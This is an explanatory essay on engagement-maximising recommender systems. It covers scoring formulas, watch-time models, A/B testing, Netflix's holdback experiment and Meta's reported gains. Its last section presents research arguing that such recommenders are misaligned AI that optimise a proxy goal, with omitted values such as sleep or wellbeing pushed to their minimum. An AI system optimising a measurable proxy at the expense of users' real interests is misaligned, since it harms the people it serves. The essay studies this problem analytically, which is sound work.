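# Recommendation Algorithms That Maximise Engagement: Success at the Measured Goal and Failure to Track Effects on Users

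## What an engagement-maximising recommender does and what its goal leaves out

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, films, songs or products, for each user of an online service. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and X all use recommenders to fill the screen users see when they open the app. Most recommenders rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments and minutes of viewing that each item will probably get from that user. The order matters because few people reach the end of the list. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

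The effects on users are disputed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that associate social media use with greater life satisfaction and others that associate it with worse mental health. Most of those studies cannot separate the recommender's effects from those of the rest of the app.

### How a feed is made

Large platforms build a feed by narrowing down the available items in stages. Moderators and automated filters first remove items that break the rules. A fast, crude search then picks a few hundred or a few thousand *candidates* from what may be billions of items. X, formerly Twitter, released its ranking code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). Its documentation, updated in May (X, 2026), describes two pools of candidates, one of recent posts from accounts the user follows and one of posts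 from the whole platform whose numerical description is close to the user's own. The user's description is a *user model*, a learned summary of a person that the recommender uses to predict what the person will do next.

Most of a recommender's machinery is used for prediction. For every candidate post, X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes similar lists for its short videos, called reels. *Facebook Reels AI system* lists predictions of how long the user is likely to watch and whether the user will keep watching reels after opening one. *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes one model that estimates whether a user will watch less than three seconds of a reel, and another that estimates whether the user will watch more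 of it than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length.

The recommender then adds the predictions up. For a user $u$ and an item $i$, a general form of the score is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)\;+\;w_T\,E[T\mid u,i]$$

where $P(a\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on the item, $E[T\mid u,i]$ is the predicted watch time in minutes, and each $w$ is a weight, the number of points the platform gives for that action or for one minute. Weights can be negative: X subtracts points for a likely block, mute or report. If every weight except $w_T$ is zero, the system maximises expected watch time and nothing else.

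The recommender sorts posts by score, then makes some final adjustments to produce the feed. X, for instance, lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. Outsiders can also change the order or selection afterwards, for example with a browser extension. Researchers call this *re-ranking*, a term engineers also use for the platform's own final adjustments.

TikTok's version of the sum became public in 2021, after Smith, a New York Times columnist, obtained an internal document. The formula, as Gizmodo reproduced it, multiplies each of four predictions by a value and adds the results. The predictions are the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the expected playing time and the chance that the user plays the video at all. The document also lists four goals for the algorithm, which Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* gives as "user value," "long-term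 user value," "creator value," and "platform value." None of these goals is a term in the formula, at least in the simplified form that the document gives.

The weights are chosen by people and strongly affect which posts rank highest. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses a file from Twitter's 2023 code release in which a like was worth half a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets. Taken at face value, those weights gave a 1% chance of such an exchange (0.75 points) more value than a certain like (0.5 points). Platforms often want weights that keep the most users in the long run, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports no consensus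 on how to find them.

Their paper also distinguishes four meanings of "the platform maximises engagement". The phrase can refer to the terms in the scoring formula, the figures that decide whether a product change goes live, a team's targets over six to twelve months, or the measures that guide the whole company, such as daily users and revenue. The figures for a product change usually come from an *A/B test* of a week or two, an experiment that randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the outcomes. The measures can differ between these levels. For example, a company may accept or reject every change by its effect on minutes spent, even if its scoring formula has no term for minutes.

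### Engagement as a proxy goal

*Engagement* here means recorded behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, likes, comments, return visits and time spent. *Retention*, the slower-changing part of engagement, is whether users still come back weeks or months later. Many companies track it separately. Stray and colleagues define engagement more narrowly, as behaviours in ordinary use that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

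Narayanan gives a practical reason for relying on the hypothesis. A company may care about revenue, happy users and even civic health, but these goals don't help a program decide which video to show one person, because nobody can trace the long-term effect of that single choice. A click or a skip arrives within seconds, for every item. Engagement is therefore a *proxy goal*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want from it.

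A proxy can fail in two ways, which writers on the subject often confuse. One is *goal misspecification*, which means giving a system a goal that omits or distorts part of what its designers or users want. This fault is present from the start. For example, a count of minutes watched has never measured whether viewers were glad they watched. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives examples of behaviour that a scoring formula can easily score wrongly, such as an angry reply or an addictive video watched out of temptation.

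*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. In engagement-maximising recommenders, the gap between the measure and its target widens as the measure is used. Stray and colleagues illustrate the law with school tests, which become a worse measure of learning once teachers start teaching to the test. Similarly, a click on a headline was a fair sign of interest until reach depended on clicks. Publishers then had a reason to write clickbait, headlines that attracted clicks but disappointed readers.

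### Satisfaction, reflective preference and wellbeing

What the proxy stands in for is itself unclear, because "good for the user" can mean at least three things.

Satisfaction in the moment is how someone feels about an item while viewing it or just after. A star-rating prompt under a video roughly measures it.

A *reflective preference* is what a person would choose, or says they want, after thinking about it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) bases its idea of "long-term user value" on these preferences and places user behaviour on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. Resharing a link without opening it is near the impulsive end, and filling in a survey is near the deliberative end. The paper concedes that the scale is imperfect, since a long comment may be an impulsive rant.

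*Wellbeing* is how a person's life and feelings are going, so it is a property of the person rather than of any video. Stray and colleagues find little agreement on how to define it. Researchers usually measure it by survey, with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent".

What people enjoy in the moment, what they endorse on reflection, and what improves their wellbeing can differ. Someone can enjoy two hours of clips late at night and wish the next morning that they had slept. Someone else can decide, after thought, to follow news of a war closely, stand by the decision, and feel worse for it. Wellbeing also depends on health, money, work and family, so a feed's effect may be hard to detect even when it is real. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom shift wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. That could mean that the effects are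 small, or that the experiments are too short and too coarse to find them.

*Revealed preference* is the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Anyone who accepts it in full has no need to survey users, because their logged behaviour would already show what they want.

### Three videos

Suppose a recommender has three videos for one user and perfectly predicts how many minutes of each the user will watch. The next day, someone asks the user to rate each video out of five.

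| Video | Predicted watch time | Next-day rating | Place by minutes | Place by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 minutes | 2 | 1st | 3rd |
| B | 6 minutes | 4 | 2nd | 2nd |
| C | 4 minutes | 5 | 3rd | 1st |

Ranking by minutes exactly reverses ranking by rating. The platform logs only the minutes, because in reality no one asked for the ratings.

Suppose an older model confused videos A and B and put each first half the time, and the user watches only the first video. Average watch time was 7.5 minutes, and the average rating would have been 3. Engineers fix the model so that A always comes first. Watch time rises by 20% to 9 minutes, while the rating falls to 2. The team sees only the gain in watch time. The log would be identical if the user had liked A and the rating had risen to 5, so the team cannot tell from it whether the change pleased the user.

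The example does not show how often real catalogues look like this table. Minutes and ratings may well agree for most videos and most people, but this cannot be determined from the minutes alone.

### From star ratings to watch time

The first recommenders asked people what they thought. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate a post with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix used star ratings, and in 2006 it released 100 million of them from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the algorithm that best predicted film ratings. But people would not rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a workshop of researchers and platform staff. Designers turned to behaviour, which they could record without extra effort from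 the user, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's past clicks.

Rewarding videos for attracting clicks encouraged clickbait. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that its video discovery features had done this, and joked about thumbnails showing cleavage. The company had already changed its suggested videos in March of that year, and in October it announced the same change for search. The new aim was to suggest videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on the next video and those watched after it.

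Ranking by watch time made sense as a cure for clickbait, because a misleading thumbnail can get people to click on a video but rarely keeps them watching for twenty minutes. Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building YouTube's recommender, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% immediately, and the company accepted the loss. The 2012 post also justified the change by saying that more watching "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". This is an argument from revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose to watch. The next lines of the post mention more revenue for YouTube's partners.

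By 2021, Goodrow was less sure that watch time measured value. He wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Using watch time had closed one gap between behaviour and value, but another remained because the metric counts minutes the same way whether viewers are absorbed or unable to stop.

### What now stands beside time

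Platforms now rarely maximise time spent alone. Most combine it with other behaviour, as Facebook did with likes, comments and reshares in 2018, and with penalties for items that a user will probably hide or report. Many also add predicted survey answers. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", and Goodrow describes a measure called "valued watchtime", which counts only the minutes spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five stars. Few viewers answer the survey, so a model estimates the other viewers' answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual items. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, Instagram also uses a language model to assess how informative a post is.

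Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows why the company wanted more than behavioural data. Meta asked random viewers to rate, from one to five, how well a video matched their interests. When its older rules of thumb had marked a video as a true interest, the viewer's answer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2%, and its prediction is now one input to the final score. This is real progress in predicting interest, but the survey covers only interest and viewers answer it in the middle of the feed, so their answers are closer to satisfaction in the moment than to reflective preference, and further still from wellbeing.

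The effect of such an addition depends on its weight. If the three videos each get one point per minute and one point per star, and the stars are also predicted perfectly, they score 11, 10 and 9, the same order as under minutes alone. At three points per star, they score 15, 18 and 19, and the order reverses. A platform can therefore truthfully say that its formula includes satisfaction while the feed stays the same. Meta's public lists include many predictions but no weights, and Moehring and colleagues ask platforms to disclose weights among their first requests.

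So the companies themselves acknowledge that users' behaviour can differ from what is of value to users. The dispute is over how much the two differ in practice, whether slower measures such as retention close the gap, and who should be responsible for closing it. The underlying measurement question is whether any recommender can excel at its goal without tracking its effects on users, and if so, whether its performance on that goal would reveal this.

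## How user modelling and parallel experiments raise time spent

Platforms raise time spent by training models to predict more accurately what each user will watch, and by running experiments to decide which versions of those models to keep. Most of the evidence for both comes from logs of user behaviour.

### From a viewing history to a vector

Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) gave an unusually full account of YouTube's system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. They described one neural network that finds candidate videos and another that ranks them. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the outputs fit the data.

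The candidate network represents each user and each video by an *embedding*, a learned vector (list) of a few hundred numbers. A video's embedding starts out random and improves during training. To compute a user's embedding, the network averages the embeddings of videos the person recently watched, combines this with a similar average for recent searches and some facts such as location, and passes the result through several layers of calculation. The network can recompute the user's embedding at each visit, so one evening's viewing can change the next morning's recommendations even if nobody has retrained the model.

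For a user vector $u$ and video vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the predicted probability that the user's next video is $i$ is

$$P(i\mid u)=\frac{e^{u\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot v_j}}$$

The product $u\cdot v_i$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one.

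In a simplified example with two-number vectors, a user has the vector (2, 0.5), and the catalogue holds a cookery video (1, 0.2), a football video (0.1, 1) and a chess video (−0.5, 0.3). The dot products of the user's vector with the video vectors are 2.1, 0.7 and −0.85, which the formula turns into probabilities of 77%, 19% and 4%.

Suppose the user watches the football video. Training then changes the vectors to make that outcome more probable. The football video's vector moves towards the user's by a step proportional to 81%, the amount by which the prediction fell short. The cookery and chess vectors move away by steps proportional to 77% and 4%. Training also changes the part of the network that produces the user's vector. After billions of such corrections, videos that the same people watch have similar vectors, even though the training data doesn't label which ones are about football.

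YouTube could have trained its recommender on explicit feedback, such as thumbs up and down and surveys inside the product. The engineers used watches instead, and counted a completed video as a positive example. According to the YouTube paper, they did this because there was orders of magnitude more viewing history than explicit feedback, and hardly any explicit feedback for obscure videos.

This choice determines what the user model contains. Training keeps whatever information helps predict which videos a person will watch. If loneliness predicts a taste for certain videos, the vector may well contain some information about loneliness, but only as a predictor of viewing. Training includes no measure of whether the person was less lonely afterwards.

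### Getting minutes out of a click model

The ranking network's task is harder because it must predict how long the user will watch. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains that watch time is zero if a user sees a video and doesn't click, and one minute if the user clicks and leaves after a minute. Expected watch time is the average over all these cases.

YouTube's engineers estimated expected watch time by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click. They weighted each clicked video by the minutes watched and gave each unclicked video a weight of one.

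To see why this works, consider $N$ occasions on which YouTube shows a video and the model has the same information, so that it must give the same answer $p$ each time. Users click on $k$ of those occasions and watch for $T_1,\dots,T_k$ minutes. Training looks for the $p$ that minimises the weighted error

$$L(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}T_i\,\log p\;-\;(N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

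$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}$$

The left-hand side is the *odds*. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by $N$ turns the top into the average watch time per showing, $E[T]$, and the bottom into one minus the click rate:

$$\text{odds}=\frac{E[T]}{1-k/N}\approx E[T]\quad\text{when } k/N \text{ is small}$$

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and ten people click and watch for six minutes each. The true average is 60/1,000, or 0.06 minutes per showing. The odds are 60/990, or about 0.0606, which is 1% too high. The value of $p$ is about 0.057, far above the real click rate of 0.01, so $p$ is no longer the probability of a click, but the system never uses it as one. The raw output of logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds, so engineers only have to take its exponential to get a score in minutes.

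The odds approximate expected watch time only when clicks are rare. Zhan and colleagues (2022) set out the algebra in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* and put YouTube's click rate at around 1%. At a click rate of 50%, the odds would be twice the expected watch time. In an app where each video starts playing by itself, there are no unclicked videos, so the formula divides by zero.

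Zhan and colleagues met this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform that then had more than 320 million daily users. To use YouTube's method, they replaced the click with a threshold, counting a viewing as positive if it lasted longer than 60% of all viewings. The method's estimates of watch time had an average error more than twice that of a model that predicted watch time directly. But it was slightly better at ordering videos, which matters more for a recommender because a feed is a ranking. Given two viewings, it picked the longer one 69.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the direct model.

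A model trained on watch time tends to favour long videos because they collect more minutes. Someone who abandons a twenty-minute video halfway has still watched ten minutes, which is more than a single viewing of a one-minute clip can add. Zhan and colleagues grouped videos by duration and predicted how a viewing would rank among viewings of similar videos, for instance longer than 70% of them, then converted that rank back into watch time. The best versions ordered about 71.5% of pairs of viewings correctly.

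They said they were worried that long videos were getting an unfair advantage over videos closer to users' interests, but they judged the correction by whether it raised total watch time. A correction that matched users' interests better but reduced watch time would have counted as a failure.

### What has replaced the 2016 design

According to Colyer's summary of the YouTube paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), making the networks wider and deeper improved both stages, and the deep ranking network predicted watch time better than the simpler models before it. Later work has the same aim but changes most of the method. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) criticises weighted logistic regression for assuming that interest rises linearly with watch time. It also describes methods that estimate, as a video plays, how likely the viewer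 is to keep watching. Researchers are still publishing corrections to watch-time prediction, such as *DADF* (2026).

One weakness of the 2016 user model was that its averages lost the order of events. Someone who watched ten beginner's guitar lessons and then ten advanced ones gets the same average as someone who watched them in reverse, though the two probably want different things next. Sequence models process the history in order and learn which earlier items matter for predicting the next one. In July 2026, Meta announced its largest single improvement to the ranking of reels, which combined faster computation with a new architecture that uses more of each user's history.

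Before anyone watches a video, its vector is close to random, because viewers supply the information that shapes it. A language model can help by analysing the content itself. Meta says in the transcript of its second-quarter results call (2026) that a language model now processes every public reel and feed post on Instagram and analyses it on dimensions "from topics to tone". The ranking models use the results as additional inputs. Over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's feed are now less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier, which Meta attributes to faster infrastructure and better models of new videos.

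YouTube has adapted a language model to recommend videos, as Devansh Tandon described in a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. His team built a compact language for videos so that Google's Gemini model could take in a user's circumstances and the last hundred videos they watched, then produce recommendations in that language. OneRec (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which *DADF* cites, replaces the separate stages of finding and ranking with one generative model. Its designers then tune the model in repeated rounds of "preference alignment", a technique borrowed from chatbot training.

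*Reinforcement learning* changes the goal itself. The models described so far predict what a user will do with one item. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring the greatest total reward over a series of steps:

$$R=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one video holds a user for nine minutes before they leave, while another holds them for six minutes and leads to eight more minutes of viewing. A ranking by expected minutes per video puts the first video on top. A system that maximises minutes over the whole visit ranks the second higher, as long as $\gamma$ isn't too small.

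A recommender in 2026 can have far more information about a video's content than YouTube's did in 2016, and look much further ahead, yet still be rewarded for much the same user behaviour. Netflix's reward function, for example, combines plays, play duration and thumbs ratings.

### How an experiment decides what ships

A model that predicts past behaviour better may not change future behaviour, so platforms try it on users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to the old or new version. In large groups, random assignment evens out differences in age, mood and habits, so any difference in average minutes is due to either the new version or chance.

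The difficulty is chance, because people vary enormously and improvements are small. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of daily minutes between users, and $n$ the number of users in each group. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real effect $\delta$ to pass that mark in 80% of experiments, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. Solving $\delta=2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ gives the rule of thumb

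$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\quad\text{users per group}$$

Suppose people use an app for an average of 40 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. To detect a change of 0.2 minutes (12 seconds), the company needs about 16 × 1,600 / 0.04 = 640,000 users in each group. Halving the size of the change quadruples the number of users needed, so detecting a change of 0.04 minutes (0.1%) takes about 16 million users per group.

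Only very large platforms can run experiments of this size. Kuaishou tested the duration correction on 5% of its users, about 16 million people, against another 5% who had the direct model. After 24 hours, watch time was 0.746% higher with the correction. Zhan and colleagues call this remarkable because production changes at Kuaishou usually add about 0.1%. The margin of error was about 0.15%, wider than the rule of thumb gives for these numbers, presumably because viewing on a single day varies more than in the example. A typical improvement at Kuaishou would therefore have been too small to detect in that test and would have needed a longer one.

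The launch decision usually involves more than one metric. At Kuaishou, watch time was the main metric, while likes, follows, shares and comments served as constraints that a change should not harm. None of the four changed significantly, and Kuaishou deployed the correction. Zhan and colleagues explain that watch time comes first because a person can like videos on several platforms, but time spent on one platform can't be spent on a rival.

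A platform can run hundreds of experiments at once on the same population by assigning users to groups afresh, and independently, for each experiment. If every test needed its own users, groups of 5% would allow at most twenty versions to be compared at a time. With independent assignment, the same person can be in the new group for a ranking model, the old group for a button and the new group for a notification. If the notification adds a minute of use, it adds that minute equally to both sides of the ranking test, which makes the measurement a little noisier but does not bias it. The results can mislead only when two changes interact, for example when each works well alone but they clash on the same screen.

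People used to have to think up, build and check each of these changes. Meta now reports that language-model agents help its engineers by evaluating content quality, spotting trends and testing ranking changes, which should let the company try more ideas.

### What accumulates

A gain of 0.2% on 40 minutes is about five seconds a day. No user would notice it. But gains multiply, and 100 launches of +0.2% give

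$$1.002^{100}\approx 1.22$$

or an increase of 22%. Forty minutes become almost 49, which adds up to more than fifty extra hours a year for the average user, though none of the hundred decisions was about more than six seconds a day.

This calculation assumes that every gain is real and lasting, but some are not. If a company tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 25 will show a statistically significant improvement by luck. Real improvements also tend to look larger at launch than they are, because teams pick the versions that did well in testing, and those versions did well partly through luck. Other gains fade as the novelty wears off. Adding up a year's launch results therefore usually overstates what the platform gained.

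Effects on users also accumulate, including those nobody measured. Two changes might each add 0.2% to time spent, one by helping people find good tutorials to learn from, and the other by removing a natural stopping point late at night, so that people don't get round to leaving. If engagement alone decides, the two changes score the same and both ship, while a change that improved people's wellbeing but reduced time spent by 0.2% would be rejected.

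Whether selecting changes that raise time spent helps or harms users overall depends on how effects on time and wellbeing are correlated across the changes engineers test. If changes that add time also tend to make people better off, selecting for time improves wellbeing without anyone having to measure it. If the extra minutes come mostly from viewing that people regret, each round of selection makes users worse off. If the two effects are unrelated, the changes that ship are on average neither better nor worse for users than the ones engineers discard. Because the tests measure time spent and not wellbeing, their results would look the same in all three cases.

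Some companies consider more than time spent. Beaupré, a YouTube director, described the company's aim as long-term value to the user, judged by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed*. But adding wellbeing to each launch decision would be much harder than adding another count from the logs. Suppose each of 100 launches lowers life satisfaction by 0.001 points on a ten-point scale, and answers have a standard deviation of two points. By the sample-size rule, detecting the harm from any one launch would take 64 million survey answers per group, while detecting the combined harm of 0.1 points would take only 6,400.

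A company could detect an accumulated effect that was invisible at each step by keeping some users on the old system throughout and surveying them. Platforms already do the first part in experiments that engineers call *holdbacks*.

### The Netflix holdback

In November 2026, Netflix published a large holdback experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). The experiment covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other subscribers had the live version, which Netflix kept updating. Every update had already passed its own test, so the holdback measured the combined effect of two months of normal updates. All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

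The updates were routine. Engineers changed how the ranking model was structured and trained, adjusted the weights on plays, play duration and thumbs, built special rankers for particular screens, and refreshed the models' training data.

Subscribers with the updated recommender watched 0.37% more hours, made 0.62% more plays, tried 1.2% more distinct titles, and watched something on 0.21% more days. These effects held steady or grew over the 60 days, which suggests that novelty did not cause them. The share of first plays in a session that started from a recommended title also rose by 0.5%.

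These are small gains from a mature system, and Aridor and colleagues put them in context. An earlier study of Netflix estimated that returning to the main algorithm from ten years before would cut the number of days with a play by 4%. Two months of updates amounted to about 5% of that gap. If Netflix kept up the same pace for a year, viewing hours would rise by about 2.2%. Netflix's subscribers watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and 0.37% of that is about 360 million hours.

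The researchers mainly wanted to know which titles gained. They divided the catalogue into "superstars" (the most-played 5% of titles), a middle tail (the next 45%) and a long tail (the bottom half). Recommendations shifted from the superstars to the middle tail, and viewing shifted with them, while the long tail barely changed. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of each title's squared share of the total. The index would be 1 if everyone watched the same title and 0.01 if viewers were split equally among a hundred titles. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

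Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it has little evidence of what someone would like. Better models learn more from the same evidence, so they can recommend moderately popular titles to the people they suit. Hits get recommended without better models, and very obscure titles still have too few viewers for the models to learn from. This is a success in prediction, and it is evidence against the common view that engagement-maximising systems push everyone towards the same few hits, at least on a subscription service with a catalogue of films and series.

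Aridor and colleagues measured how well titles suited viewers by counting thumbs up and titles watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. Subscribers with the updated recommender gave 0.57% more thumbs up and watched 1.3% more titles for that long. But they also started more titles, and both measures fell slightly as a share of titles played. These declines were statistically significant. Other measures, such as the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down, did not clearly change. The researchers suggest that the extra plays were of marginal titles that people would otherwise have skipped, since people generally choose less well-suited titles the more they watch. In further analysis, they could not establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse than those they replaced.

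The paper treats the rise in engagement as its key test of whether the recommendations served people better, on the grounds that users play a new title only if they prefer it to the alternative. In its own model of choice, however, a title has some true value to the user, and a recommendation adds a bonus $b$ when the user chooses. If doing something else is worth zero, a user will play any recommended title with a true value above $-b$, including some that are worth less than not watching. Aridor and colleagues interpret the bonus as effort saved in searching, in which case the user loses nothing. But if part of the bonus is just the pull of whatever is on the screen, some of the added hours are a loss to the user. Data on hours viewed cannot distinguish between these two interpretations.

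### Meta's gains in 2026

Meta's figures are much larger than Netflix's, though they rest on weaker evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that total time spent on Instagram had risen by double digits from a year earlier, "largely driven by improvements to our Feed and Reels recommendations". Time spent on Facebook video grew by 9% worldwide and by more than 10% in the United States and Canada, where she credited better ranking. In October 2025, Meta had already credited its recommendation systems with 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based app, in the third quarter (transcript of third-quarter results call, 2025).

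A comparison with the previous year has no control group, so it also includes the effects of new users, new features and world events, such as the football World Cup, part of which fell in the second quarter of 2026. Total time clearly grew, but the recommender's share of that growth is Meta's estimate. Meta can draw on its own experiments to make that estimate, while outsiders see only the result it reports to shareholders.

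A figure from the same call provides a rough check on that estimate. Meta's largest single improvement to reels ranking increased the number of sessions on Instagram by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. At that rate, it would take about 64 launches to raise sessions by 10%, and the other launches had smaller effects. Sessions don't measure time spent, and Li said this launch was particularly strong on time spent, without giving a number. Still, growth of 10% a year through ranking alone would require either many successful launches or much larger effects on time than on sessions. A company that runs parallel experiments on billions of people could plausibly achieve that many successful launches.

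Li described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". The Netflix experiment gives some reason to be cautious about that inference, because hours rose while the share of plays that received a thumbs up fell slightly.

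## The view that the goal is misspecified and omitted values are lost

Some AI researchers see engagement-maximising recommenders as misaligned AI that billions of people already use. They include Stuart Russell and Jonathan Stray, both of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. They accept that platforms are good at raising time spent, but object that the goal leaves out most of what people care about, so a better optimiser can do more harm to the values it omits.

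### Recommenders as a present case of misalignment

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a recent interview, gives his explanation of why this stopped working. In a laboratory, a robot can do so little that people can foresee most of the consequences. In the real world, a system has many more options, and some of them satisfy the objective in ways nobody wanted. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

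Russell applies the argument to social media. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that algorithms affect billions of people and that "we've given them a free pass for far too long". He also argues that constant nudging changes what people want, but the case for misalignment doesn't depend on this, because an incomplete goal can do damage even if users' preferences never change.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, define alignment as making an AI system act on the values of whoever it acts for. For recommenders, they want this to cover the goals of users, designers and society. They count clickbait among the earliest recognised failures of this kind. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the misalignment "functional" because the systems work as designed but optimise signals that diverge from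 what people value.

Some recent evidence matches what this argument predicts. A study of X that Stanford University (2026) described in August found that a post was more likely to reach someone's "For You" feed if it conflicted with that person's professed values than if it matched them. *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, an article on the same study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. But a mismatch in values does not necessarily harm users, because someone who values kindness may still want to read about cruelty, if only to oppose it.

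The evidence of harm is weaker, as supporters of the view have acknowledged. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend about 100 million years of life on these systems every year. They reasoned that if better-aligned systems made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was an assumption, and in 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". Lerman also concedes that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health.

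So the case rests heavily on theory, and in particular on the claim that omitted values suffer *because* the system optimises the others.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make that claim most precisely in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, where they call recommenders "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of the problem. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that a person values, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, such as entertainment, sleep or time with friends. The true value $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ determines which combinations are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up a shared resource such as time or attention. Each attribute $i$ can't fall below a floor $b_i$.

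The designer gives an optimiser a proxy goal that rises with $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J<L$, and does not depend on the rest. The optimiser then moves the world through possible states, raising the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

If the optimiser settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose sleep was omitted and was still above its minimum. The optimiser could cut sleep slightly, use the freed time for something the proxy measures, and score higher, so it would not have settled there.

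That may be harmless if the floor is comfortable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not:

- The proxy stays fixed, and the optimiser pushes it all the way to its upper limit.
- For every level of value $u$, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ is *compact*. In this setting, that means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$.
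- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, true value eventually falls to $u$ or below, or keeps returning there if the optimiser never settles. This holds for any $u$, provided that the floor is low enough for that $u$. The loss can therefore be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can fall without limit. The result holds whichever attributes the designer included, as long as at least one is missing.

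The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least some level $u$. This set is compact, so the proxy reaches a maximum in it, at a state $s^*$. Taking a little of an omitted attribute away from $s^*$ frees some resource, which can be used to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set and be worth less than $u$. An optimiser that pushes the proxy to its limit will eventually pass the best score in the set, and every state it reaches from then on will be worth less than $u$.

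Compactness sounds exotic, but diminishing returns usually produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Given two technical assumptions about the form of $U$ and $C$, compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. People with plenty of entertainment gain little from more of it, while each further hour of lost sleep harms them more than the one before.

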